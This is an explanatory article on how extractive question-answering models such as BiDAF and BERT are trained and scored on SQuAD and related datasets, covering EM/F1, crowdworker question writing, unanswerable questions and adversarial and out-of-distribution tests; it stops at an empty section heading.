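# Robustness of extractive reading comprehension models to adversarial and out-of-distribution passages

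## The task, the models and the scores

Extractive reading comprehension is a natural language processing task in which a program receives a question and a passage, usually one paragraph, and answers by marking a span, which is a continuous run of words in the passage. The program therefore cannot compose an answer in its own words. Research on machine reading goes back at least to a 1999 collection of 600 comprehension questions for American schoolchildren, far too few to train a neural network. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a large enough collection, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with 107,785 question-answer pairs that paid online workers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles.

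By 2018 the best models scored higher on SQuAD than the human baseline its creators had measured. A model is robust if its score stays high when the passage changes, for instance when someone adds a misleading sentence or edits a detail, or when the text comes from product reviews instead of an encyclopedia.

One SQuAD passage describes Super Bowl 50, the championship game of the 2015 American football season, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, displays it as a sample record. Shortened, its second sentence reads:

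> The AFC champion Denver Broncos defeated the NFC champion Carolina Panthers 24–10.

The AFC and the NFC are the two conferences of the National Football League (NFL), and each sends its champion to the Super Bowl. The question is "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" and the answer is the span "Denver Broncos". A reader has to make a small inference, because the word "represented" is not in the sentence. The reader also has to reject "Carolina Panthers", which is also an NFL team and appears five words later.

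SQuAD questions come without answer choices, so a model must choose from all the spans in the passage. A passage of $n$ words contains $n(n+1)/2$ spans, or 78 for the twelve words above and 7,260 for a 120-word paragraph. But spans are easier to grade than free-form answers.

### How a span-prediction model picks its answer

Most extractive models predict where the answer starts and where it ends, which avoids scoring thousands of spans one by one. They are called span-prediction models. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the Google model of that name, describes the simplest version of this design.

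BERT splits the question and the passage into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones are broken into fragments. The input is a single sequence made up of an opening marker, the question, a separator and the passage. Each piece enters as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the piece itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. A stack of layers (12 in the smaller model, 24 in the larger) then revises every vector by self-attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. After the last layer, piece $i$ has a final vector $T_i$ of 768 or 1,024 numbers. Because the sequence includes the question, the final vector for "Broncos" changes when the question does.

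The output layer is tiny by comparison. It consists of a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, each as long as $T_i$. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ gives a score for the answer starting at piece $i$, and a softmax turns the scores for the whole passage into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P^{\text{start}}_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}}, \qquad P^{\text{end}}_j = \frac{e^{E \cdot T_j}}{\sum_k e^{E \cdot T_k}}$$

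The model answers with the span from token $i$ to token $j$ that has the highest total $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, subject to $j \geq i$ so that the span does not end before it begins. This is also the span with the largest product of start and end probabilities. Implementations often cap the span's length; Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021), a course handout, sets the cap at 15 words.

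Training needs only the annotated positions. If the marked answer starts at $a$ and ends at $b$, the loss for that question is

$$L = -\log P^{\text{start}}_a - \log P^{\text{end}}_b$$

and training adjusts $S$, $E$ and all the weights underneath to lower its average over the training questions. A model that puts probability 1 on both correct positions has a loss of 0. One that puts 0.5 on each has a loss of about 1.39.

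The formula treats start and end as independent, so the highest-scoring span can run from the start of one candidate answer to the end of another. Suppose a model reading the example gives "Denver" a start probability of 0.50 and "Carolina" 0.45, and gives "Broncos" an end probability of 0.45 and "Panthers" 0.50. Each team's name then scores 0.225, but the stretch from "Denver" to "Panthers" scores 0.25, so the model returns all eight words, which is not a plausible answer. The model in *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) avoids this by giving every candidate span a single score, though the number of candidates grows with the square of the passage's length. In the paper's experiments, the independence assumption reduced accuracy. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020) describes independence as the usual choice of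 the strongest systems of its time, and proposes a compound objective that also trains on the joint span probability.

### Recurrent models and pretrained transformers

Before BERT, the typical SQuAD model was recurrent, meaning it read the words in order and carried a running state from one to the next. The best known is BiDAF, a six-layer model introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016). BiDAF encodes the question and the passage separately, then computes a similarity between every passage word and every question word. It uses these similarities to give each passage word a mixture of the question words most relevant to it. It also averages the passage words, giving most weight to those that closely resemble some question word, and passes the result to every position in the passage. After more recurrent layers, the model outputs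 probabilities for the answer's start and end. Training uses the same loss as above.

BERT is a transformer, so it uses self-attention instead of recurrent layers. Because the question and passage share one sequence, it also needs no separate stage to compare them. The models differ more in what they have learned before SQuAD training. BiDAF starts with pretrained word vectors and learns the rest of its 2.6 million parameters from roughly 90,000 training examples. BERT has up to 340 million parameters, which Devlin and colleagues first trained on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the model predict them. The only new parameters when SQuAD training begins are $S$ and $E$, which total 2,048 numbers in the larger model. A single BiDAF model reached 77.3 F1 (a score for word overlap, defined below) on the SQuAD test set in 2016, and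 a single large BERT model reached 91.8 in 2018 with some extra training on another question set.

Compact encoders like BERT are still used for extraction. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compares models that extract evidence for a query from computational linguistics papers. A small model based on ModernBERT, a newer encoder, scored 53.6 on word-level F1. The best large language model in the comparison scored 48.7, although it has at least a thousand times as many parameters. The benchmark has only 100 annotated rows, so the margin is uncertain. The large language models found more of the relevant text, while the small encoder more often returned nothing when a piece of text was irrelevant.

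### What the loss does not ask for

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the annotated start and end of the answer, so it doesn't require the model to check that the passage supports the answer. A model could work out that a conference champion represents its conference, or it could pick the team name nearest to the letters "AFC". Both methods would give an equally low loss on this question, so which one a model learns depends on the training data and has to be found out by experiment.

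Every question in the first version of SQuAD has an answer in its passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) argues that a model therefore only has to select the span that seems most related to the question, without deciding whether the text entails that answer.

The softmax also makes it hard to compare answers from different passages, as Clark and Gardner (2017) explain in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*. Adding the same constant to every score in a passage leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss depends only on how spans score relative to others in the same passage. If a passage contains no answer, the probabilities still sum to one and some span still ranks highest. The raw scores, taken before the softmax, are also a poor guide, because training never required them to be comparable between passages. Clark and Gardner ran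 a paragraph-level model on several SQuAD paragraphs for the same question and found cases where it was more confident in an answer from the wrong paragraph. When asked who Warsz was, the model had the correct answer, "nobleman", available in one paragraph, but it gave higher confidence to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", who also fits a question about a person, from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw.

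One of their remedies was to train on several paragraphs at once, some without an answer, with a single softmax denominator across all of them, so that spans from different paragraphs compete directly. For SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 version that includes unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues instead let the opening marker of the sequence stand for "no answer". If $C$ is the marker's final vector, the score for abstaining is $S \cdot C + E \cdot C$, and the model gives a span only when the best one beats that score by a threshold tuned on the development set. Being able to abstain is useful, but the loss still rewards whatever feature separates answerable from unanswerable questions in the training data, even if that feature has little to do with what the passage states.

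### Exact match and F1

Two scores measure how closely a predicted span matches the reference answer, which a human annotator marked. Before computing either score, the official evaluation script, which Hugging Face also hosts, converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces.

Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

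$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model predicts "the Broncos", scoring removes the article and leaves one predicted word, "broncos". Precision is 1 because that word is in the reference, and recall is 1/2 because the reference has two words. F1 is $2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \,/\, (1 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 2/3$, or about 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, and EM is 0.

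Most people would accept "the Broncos" as correct, so here EM is too strict and F1 somewhat strict. F1 can also be too lenient, because it counts words without regard to their order or meaning. "Denver" alone, which names a city, also scores 67. In a more serious example from the Stanford handout, a passage says that the police returned the inventor Nikola Tesla to the town of Gospić for "not having a residence permit". A model that answered "having a residence permit" would reverse the reason and still score 86. A loss of a few F1 points can therefore reflect a serious error or only a trivial difference in where the answer begins.

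Human annotators also often disagree about the exact span, mostly because one includes an inessential phrase, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". To measure human performance and make the scoring more robust, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two further answers for every question in the development and test sets. The script compares a prediction with each reference, keeps the highest EM and the highest F1, and then averages over all questions. The prediction "the Broncos" would have scored 100 on both measures if one annotator had marked only "Broncos", but all three chose "Denver Broncos", so the extra references make no difference. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no reference span to compare, so abstaining scores 100 on both measures and any other response scores 0.

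### Three kinds of test

An in-distribution test, such as SQuAD's own test set, uses examples from the same source as the training data, collected by the same procedure. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from another source or made by another procedure. For example, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) repeated the SQuAD procedure on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. An adversarial test uses examples built or chosen to make models fail while people still succeed.

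Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, formally defined adversarial examples for SQuAD. An adversary is a function that takes a passage, a question and an answer and returns an altered set of the three. A model's standard accuracy is its average F1 on the original examples, and its adversarial accuracy is its average F1 on the altered ones. The altered example must stay close to the original, and a human must judge its stated answer to be correct for the new passage and question. For example, if an edit to the Super Bowl passage replaced Denver with another team, the stated answer would have to change too.

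Checking human performance also matters for out-of-distribution tests. A model's F1 can fall on a new set of questions because they are harder or vaguer than the old ones, and researchers can only tell whether this has happened by scoring people on the same questions.

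## How crowdworkers write the questions and mark the answers

To create SQuAD, crowdworkers (paid online workers) read a Wikipedia paragraph, typed questions about it and highlighted the answers. People who write questions after reading a text tend to reuse its words, and much of what a model can exploit in SQuAD comes from this reuse. Some other datasets use questions written by people who had not read the text. This reduces the shared wording but also brings longer documents, wrong labels and many questions with no answer.

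### The SQuAD procedure

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly selected 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the pages linking to an article. They removed images, figures and tables and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. They then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing. The test set is therefore in-distribution, although it shares no articles with the training set.

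The workers came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such tasks. They had to be in the United States or Canada and to have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, with 97% of their work accepted. They were asked to write five questions per paragraph in about four minutes, or four or three if they could not manage five. Writing five left about 48 seconds per question, including the time to read the paragraph and mark the answer. The pay was $9 an hour, or 60 cents for a four-minute paragraph and 12 cents for each of five questions. The finished dataset averages 4.6 questions per paragraph, close to the target.

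Rajpurkar and colleagues expected workers to copy from the passage and tried to prevent it. Above every paragraph, workers saw a reminder to avoid its words and phrases and to ask hard questions. The task page showed examples of good and bad questions with reasons, and the software disabled copying and pasting from the passage. Workers therefore couldn't paste in a sentence and replace its subject with "who", but they could still retype most of it. For example, one question in the dataset is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", and the sentence it is based on is "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." The worker only replaced "students" with "who" and "thronged" with "went".

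The worker who wrote a question also marked its answer by highlighting the smallest piece of the paragraph that answered it, so every question entered the dataset with an answer from the passage. The workers who supplied extra reference answers for the development and test sets saw only the questions and paragraphs, and had a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. They could submit a question without marking anything if no span answered it, and at least one of them did so for 2.6% of the questions.

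### What the questions and answers look like

Rajpurkar and colleagues used automatic language-analysis tools to sort the development-set answers by type. Dates and other numbers make up 19.8%, and names of people, places and other entities make up 32.6%. Common noun phrases such as "property damage" account for 31.8%. The remaining 15.8% are adjective phrases, verb phrases such as "returned to Earth", clauses and a few other answers.

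Just over half of the answers are names, dates or numbers, and the question often indicates the type, since "when" asks for a date and "who" usually asks for a person. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that a date or number usually has only a few plausible candidates. The answers are also short, as expected from the instruction to highlight the smallest segment. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that SQuAD 2.0 questions average 10 words, passages 120 and answers 3.

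To see what reasoning readers need to answer the questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues took four questions from each of the 48 articles in the development set and labelled the 192 examples by hand. One example can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| How the question differs from the passage | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 64.1% | "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" where the passage lists "current faculty" |
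| Synonyms | 33.3% | "called" for "referred to as" |
| Evidence in several sentences | 13.6% | The answer sentence begins with "They", and an earlier one names the galleries it refers to |
| World knowledge | 9.1% | "governing bodies" for the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union |
| Ambiguous or disputed answer | 6.1% | "the main goal" of criminal punishment, where the passage has "a major goal" |

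All 192 examples differed from the passage in vocabulary or structure, but these differences don't necessarily make the task demanding. The most common difference is structural, and a question can rearrange a sentence while keeping its distinctive words. The question in the Shakespeare example keeps "Shakespeare", "scholar" and "faculty".

Rajpurkar and colleagues also automatically measured how much the structure of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. Their method starts from a word the two share and traces the grammatical links from it to the question word in the question, and to the answer in the answer sentence. The score is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one path into the other, using whichever shared word gives the lowest count. The Luther question scores 0, because "who" relates to "went" just as "students" relates to "thronged".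 A question about the impact of the high school education movement "on the presence of skilled workers" scores 6, because the passage only has "there was an increase in skilled workers". Scores in the development set vary widely. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that a question with a low score can still be hard, because a wrong candidate may fit the same pattern.

Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, labelled a larger sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions on a different scale. In 39.8% of them, the important words exactly match words near the answer, so a keyword search could do well. Another 34.3% paraphrase a single sentence. About a fifth require the reader to infer from incomplete information or combine several sentences, and the rest have no clear answer. The researchers were introducing a rival dataset and had some reason to make SQuAD look easy, but when a question fitted two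 categories, they chose the harder one.

Lim, Kim and Lee (2019), in *KorQuAD1.0*, followed the SQuAD procedure with Korean Wikipedia and collected about 70,000 questions. Hoping for more varied language, they gave each passage to three workers and let each write at most three questions. They also asked workers to use their own words, as SQuAD had. In a sample of 280 questions, 56.4% still only reordered or restructured the supporting sentence. Another 19.6% needed several sentences to answer, a somewhat larger share than in SQuAD.

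*TyDi QA* (2020), which introduced a set of questions in 11 languages, argues that people who have read the answer before writing a question are primed to use the same words and grammar. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017) suggests that questions can often be answered from a small stretch of text because annotators wrote them from the document, or because someone used a search engine to find a document that answers them explicitly.

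### Questions from people who have not read the text

The main alternatives to SQuAD differ from it in who asks the question and in what the model has to read.

| Dataset | Who wrote the question | What the model reads | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworker who had read the paragraph | One Wikipedia paragraph | 120 words |
| NewsQA | Crowdworker who had seen a headline and summary | One CNN article | 709 words |
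| Natural Questions | Google user | One Wikipedia article | 131 paragraphs |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiast | Web pages or Wikipedia articles | 2,895 words per document |
| SearchQA | Writer for a television quiz | About 50 search-result snippets | About 1,850 words in all |

NewsQA is the closest to SQuAD, because its questions also come from crowdworkers and its answers are highlighted spans. Trischler and colleagues drew 12,744 articles from CNN and showed the question writers only the headline and the summary points that CNN publishes with each story. They rejected questions that overlapped heavily with the summary. In one example from the writing task, the summary says that several women will share the 2011 Nobel Peace Prize, and the questions are "Who were the prize winners?" and "What country were the prize winners from?" The writer of the second question assumed a single country,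 but the winners came from Liberia and Yemen. Someone who had read the whole story would be less likely to make that mistake.

A second group of workers then read the full article and highlighted an answer, rejected the question as nonsensical, or reported that the article did not answer it. An average of 2.7 workers saw each question. For 43.2% of the questions, no two workers agreed, so a third group chose the best of the proposed answers or rejected them all. Of the 119,633 questions, 86.0% ended up with an answer that at least two people supported. Workers agreed that another 9.5% had no answer, and they did not agree on the remaining 4.5%.

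NewsQA's answers are more varied than SQuAD's. When sorted automatically by much the same method, 18.3% are clauses, compared with 3.7% in SQuAD, and 41.1% are names, dates or numbers, compared with 52.4%. Longer answers give people more room to disagree about where a span should begin and end. Trischler and colleagues had the same four English speakers answer 1,000 questions from each dataset, and the speakers scored 69.4 F1 on NewsQA and 80.7 on SQuAD.

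Natural Questions, released by Google researchers in 2019, uses real queries that people typed into Google's search engine. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) explain that an annotator receives a query with a Wikipedia article and looks for a paragraph that answers the query. If there is one, the annotator also marks a short answer inside it where possible. In the training data, 35.2% of the questions have a short answer, 14.7% have only a paragraph, and 50.1% have neither. Annotators also have to choose "unanswerable" when the necessary information is spread over more than one paragraph, so the article may still answer a question with that label.

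Asai and Choi examined 450 such questions that all annotators had marked as having no answer. They judged 38% to be invalid, meaning too vague, ambiguous or subjective to have a definite answer. One such query is just the name of a country duo followed by an album title. In about half of the sample, the question was reasonable but no paragraph in the article answered it, as when a query about the Indian states with international borders came with the general article "Border". In 3%, the question had a false premise, for instance that a Harry Potter film came out in 2008. In 8%, the annotators had missed an answer that was in the article, so a model that found it would be marked wrong.

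The wording of real queries can also hint at whether they are answerable. Asai and Choi trained a classifier on the question alone, and it predicted whether a Natural Questions query was answerable with 72.7% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for always guessing the more common label. Some queries are worded for a multiple-choice test, with phrases such as "which of the following", and have no answer in an encyclopedia. Others call for a top-ten list, which a single paragraph rarely contains.

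TriviaQA and SearchQA start from existing questions and answers. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They searched Bing for each question, downloaded the top 10 pages after excluding trivia sites, and added Wikipedia articles about the people and things the question mentioned. They kept only documents that contained the answer string.

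Joshi and colleagues assumed that a document containing the answer string answers the question, instead of having people mark where the answer is. This approach is called distant supervision. One of their questions asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*, but a page that merely describes it as a 1961 war film contains the right string without mentioning the campaign. A human annotator checked a sample and found that the documents were sufficient for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. In the rest, the training label can point to words that don't support the answer. For evaluation, Joshi and colleagues also released 1,975 examples that the annotator had verified.

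A model like BiDAF needs a marked span to train on, so Joshi and colleagues marked the first occurrence of the answer string. They also cut each document to its first 800 words, because BiDAF could not handle longer ones. In a sample of 100 of BiDAF's errors, 15 involved an answer that lay beyond the cut. Such errors are unrelated to understanding the question, and they make a low TriviaQA score hard to compare with a SQuAD score.

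Joshi and colleagues labelled 100 of the Wikipedia examples with nearly the same categories that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used for SQuAD. The questions differ from the evidence in sentence structure about as often as SQuAD's (69% against 64.1%) and use synonyms somewhat more often (41% against 33.3%). Far more of them need evidence from more than one sentence (40% against 13.6%). Different people labelled the two datasets, so the smaller differences may mean little.

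Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) built *SearchQA* from questions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They searched Google for each question and kept the short text snippets from the results page, not the pages themselves. To keep the answer from being too easy to find, they removed snippets that repeated the question exactly or contained words such as "quiz" and "trivia". They dropped a question if fewer than 40 pages came back, if no snippet contained the answer, or if the answer was longer than three words. That left 140,461 questions.

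The snippets are often fragments. Thirteen master's students who answered test set questions using the snippets got 67.0% right when the answers were single words, and 42.9% in a group that also had longer answers. Dunn and colleagues suspect that noisy snippets and fatigue lowered the scores. Such low scores make the dataset awkward for testing robustness, because a model may answer wrongly only because the text was unclear.

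Answers are still largely predictable in both trivia datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA. In TriviaQA, 92.85% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and 73.5% of 200 sampled questions describe the kind of answer quite precisely, as in "Which politician". In SearchQA, the average answer is 1.5 words long. Trivia questions copy less from the passages because they were written separately, but their writers still want a short answer that nobody can dispute.

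### How much wording the questions share with the text

Raw word overlap is hard to compare between datasets because a long article will contain more of a question's words by chance. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, avoided this problem by comparing SQuAD with OneStopQA, a multiple-choice dataset based on Guardian articles, with passages and questions similar in length to SQuAD's. OneStopQA questions tend to require inference, and their answers usually don't appear word for word in the text. On average, 53% of the words in a SQuAD question also occur in its passage, compared with 46% for OneStopQA. For content words, which exclude words like "the" and "of", the figures are 49% and 38%, and for two-word sequences they are roughly 21% and 12%.

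For a model it matters more whether the shared words lead to the right sentence. Trischler and colleagues tested this with a method that involves no training. It scores each sentence $S_i$ by the words it shares with the question $Q$, giving rarer words more weight, and picks the sentence with the highest total:

$$S_* = \arg\max_i \sum_{w \in S_i \cap Q} \text{isf}(w)$$

Here $\text{isf}(w)$, the inverse sentence frequency, is high for a word that occurs in few sentences. This formula found the sentence with the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD development questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA's. *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension* (2018) also reports a figure of about 80% for SQuAD.

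NewsQA articles are longer than SQuAD paragraphs, so the formula has more sentences to choose from. To check whether length explained the gap, Trischler and colleagues joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article. With nine paragraphs joined, or about 40 sentences, the formula was still right 71.0% of the time, so length accounts for only a small part of the difference. Hiding the article from the question writers may not explain all of the rest, because the two datasets also differ in genre and NewsQA's makers filtered out questions that copied the summary.

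Search experiments also suggest that SQuAD questions share many words with their passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) compared a neural search system with BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared keywords. On Natural Questions, the neural system's top 20 results included a passage with the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. The neural system did consistently better on four of the five datasets, all but SQuAD. The paper conjectures that keyword search benefits from SQuAD's high word overlap, and that SQuAD's training questions cover a very skewed sample of topics because they come from only about 500 articles, with about 200 questions for each.

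Word overlap can also return when passages are chosen after the question is written. *PolQA* (2022), a Polish question-answering dataset, includes passages that annotators found by hand and passages they selected from keyword search results. The hand-found passages that answer the question contain 35.6% of its words, counting different forms of a word as the same. Keyword-search passages that answer the question contain 51.5% of its words, and those that don't answer it still contain 47.9%. TriviaQA and SearchQA also used the question as a search query, so their texts probably share more words with the questions than you would expect from texts written independently of them.

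*TyDi QA* observed that by 2020 models had mostly solved the datasets whose question writers saw the answer, while Natural Questions remained largely unsolved. The wording of the questions is only part of the reason. Asai and Choi gave ETC, a strong model of that year, the correct paragraph for each Natural Questions query and told it what type of answer to give, if any. Its F1 on short answers rose from 57.4 to 68.3, well above the 57.5 of a single human annotator. Much of the difficulty had been in finding the right paragraph and deciding whether to answer, and the 2016 version of SQuAD requires neither.

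## Which SQuAD scores can be compared

SQuAD has three versions, and the newest includes unanswerable questions, so an F1 score on it can mean something very different from the same score on an earlier version. Human scores also differ between versions, partly because researchers measured them in different ways.

| | Version 1.0 (2016) | Version 1.1 (2016) | Version 2.0 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
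| Questions | 107,785 | 107,702 | 151,054 |
| Training set | 80% of 536 articles | 87,599 questions, 442 articles | 130,319 questions, 442 articles |
| Development set | 48 articles | 10,570 questions, 48 articles | 11,873 questions, 35 articles |
| Test set | 10% of 536 articles | 9,533 questions, 46 articles | 8,862 questions, 28 articles |
| Unanswerable questions | None by design | None by design | 33.4% of training, 50.1% of development, 48.9% of test |
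| Scoring | EM and F1 against the best-matching reference | Same as 1.0 | Same for answerable questions; 100 or 0 for unanswerable ones |
| Human EM / F1 on the test set | 77.0 / 86.8 | 82.3 / 91.2 | 86.8 / 89.5 |

### What changed between 1.0 and 1.1

Rajpurkar and colleagues released version 1.0 in June 2016 and used it for all the experiments in their first paper. Version 1.1 followed within about four months. According to Miller and colleagues, who later repeated the procedure with the original code, the cleaning for version 1.1 made the spacing in answers consistent, removed malformed answers, and dropped any article left with fewer than two questions per paragraph on average. The three parts of version 1.1 together have 83 fewer questions than version 1.0. Both versions have 536 articles, so the rule about sparse articles seems to have removed none at this step.

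The change made little difference to models. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that one early neural model had similar results on both versions. Papers from the time also mix the two. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) reports results on 1.1 but gives the question total of 1.0. It lists those results beside the 51.0 F1 of a logistic regression model (a simple statistical model with hand-designed features) that was tested on 1.0. Its best single model reached 73.7 F1, and 83 questions out of more than 100,000 can't explain a gap that large. The human score, however, rose by 4.4 F1 between the two versions.

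There is no SQuAD 3.0, although TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, lists the dataset as 3.0.0. That is the version number of the loading code, which corrects 19 examples whose answer positions were wrong.

### How crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted unanswerable questions that a model could not spot with a simple rule. Each of these questions had to be relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a model could reject it for sharing too few words with the text. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. Otherwise, if a question asked for a company and the paragraph named none, a model could abstain without working out what the paragraph meant.

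For example, a paragraph about American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. One worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, but "Bald Eagle Protection Act" looks like the right kind of answer.

Each worker received a whole article from version 1.1, with its existing questions as inspiration, and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. The suggested time was seven minutes per paragraph, and the pay was $10.50 an hour. Some workers misunderstood the task and gave up partway, so the researchers discarded the questions of anyone who had written 25 or fewer for an article. They applied the same filter to the answerable questions from version 1.1, which removed 778 of them from the training set. The final dataset has 53,775 unanswerable questions. Only 285 of the 442 training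 articles have any.

For the SQuAD 2.0 development and test sets, the researchers dropped every article for which they had no unanswerable questions. This removed 13 of the 48 development articles and 18 of the 46 test articles. Super Bowl 50, Nikola Tesla and Martin Luther are on the SQuAD website's list of 1.1 development articles but not on its 2.0 list, so the question about the AFC champion is missing from version 2.0. The 2.0 development set keeps 5,928 answerable questions, or 56% of those in version 1.1. A 2.0 score on the answerable questions alone therefore still covers fewer articles than a 1.1 score.

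Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the development set's unanswerable questions by hand and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | Share | What the passage has | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Some hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
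| Name, number or date swapped | 21% | A sea-level projection from the third report of a series | A question about the projection in the fourth report |
| Mutually exclusive wording | 15% | The broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle and returned | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
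| Other cases with no answer implied | 24% | A 2011 study blamed the bacterium *Y. pestis* for the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, classes all of these except the last as questions with a false premise. That fits the BSkyB question, since the offer had a condition, but not "Who discovered Y. pestis?", which is a sensible question that the passage doesn't answer. A helpful person would correct the first question and say that the passage doesn't answer the second, but SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks for abstaining on either.

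The 7% are labelling errors. The sample had only 100 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. If it is 7% in the test set, about 300 of the 4,332 "unanswerable" questions there have an answer in the passage, and a model that answered every question correctly would lose 3.4 points.

The plausible but wrong answers that question writers supplied worked as distractors. When people or models answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the one supplied for that question.

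Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested whether unanswerable questions generated automatically would be as hard as those written by people. One method paired a SQuAD question with a different paragraph from the same article. The other edited existing questions by rule, for example by swapping a name or number for a similar one. They trained and tested the same three models on each kind of data. The best F1 was 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs, 89.6 with the edited questions and 67.6 with the questions people wrote. A score on unanswerable questions therefore depends heavily on how the questions were made, which is a reason for caution with any dataset that contains automatically generated ones.

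### Why scores do not carry over from 1.1 to 2.0

Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions in a test set, $A$ the model's average F1 on the answerable ones, and $R$ the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. Its overall F1 is then

$$F_1 = (1-u)\,A + u\,R$$

In the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions (48.9%) are unanswerable. A program that always abstains gets all of these right and every other question wrong, so it scores 48.9. On version 1.1, where every question has an answer, it would score 0. A model that never abstains and has an F1 of 85.8 on answerable questions would score about 44 on version 2.0, which is lower than the program that always abstains.

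In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three model designs on SQuAD 2.0: BiDAF-No-Answer, a version of BiDAF that can abstain; DocQA, the model by Clark and Gardner; and DocQA with ELMo, which adds word vectors from a pretrained language model. For comparison, they quoted scores already reported for similar designs on SQuAD 1.1.

| | F1 on 1.1 test set | F1 on 2.0 test set |
|---|---|---|
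| Always abstaining | 0 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Human | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The best model architecture scored 5.4 points below humans on SQuAD 1.1 and 23.2 points below them on SQuAD 2.0. Its score of 66.3 on version 2.0 is only 17.4 points higher than the score for always abstaining.

An overall score of 66.3 is also ambiguous. By the formula above, a model could reach it with 85.8 F1 on answerable questions while abstaining on 46% of the unanswerable ones, or with only 34 F1 on answerable questions while abstaining on all the unanswerable ones. The first model would invent many answers, while the second would often give no answer, or a poor one, when the text contained a good one.

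The same averaging can hide a change in a model's behaviour. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD 2.0 passages with versions that Wikipedia editors had revised. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, F1 fell by 2.76% on answerable questions and rose by 1.71% on unanswerable ones, so overall F1 fell by only 0.71%.

The gap between EM and F1 also differs between the two versions. From 1.1 to 2.0, human EM rises from 82.3 to 86.8, while human F1 falls from 91.2 to 89.5. The correct response to about half of the 2.0 questions is to abstain, and F1 can't give partial credit on those questions. Someone who compared only EM might conclude that people found 2.0 easier.

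### How researchers measured the human scores

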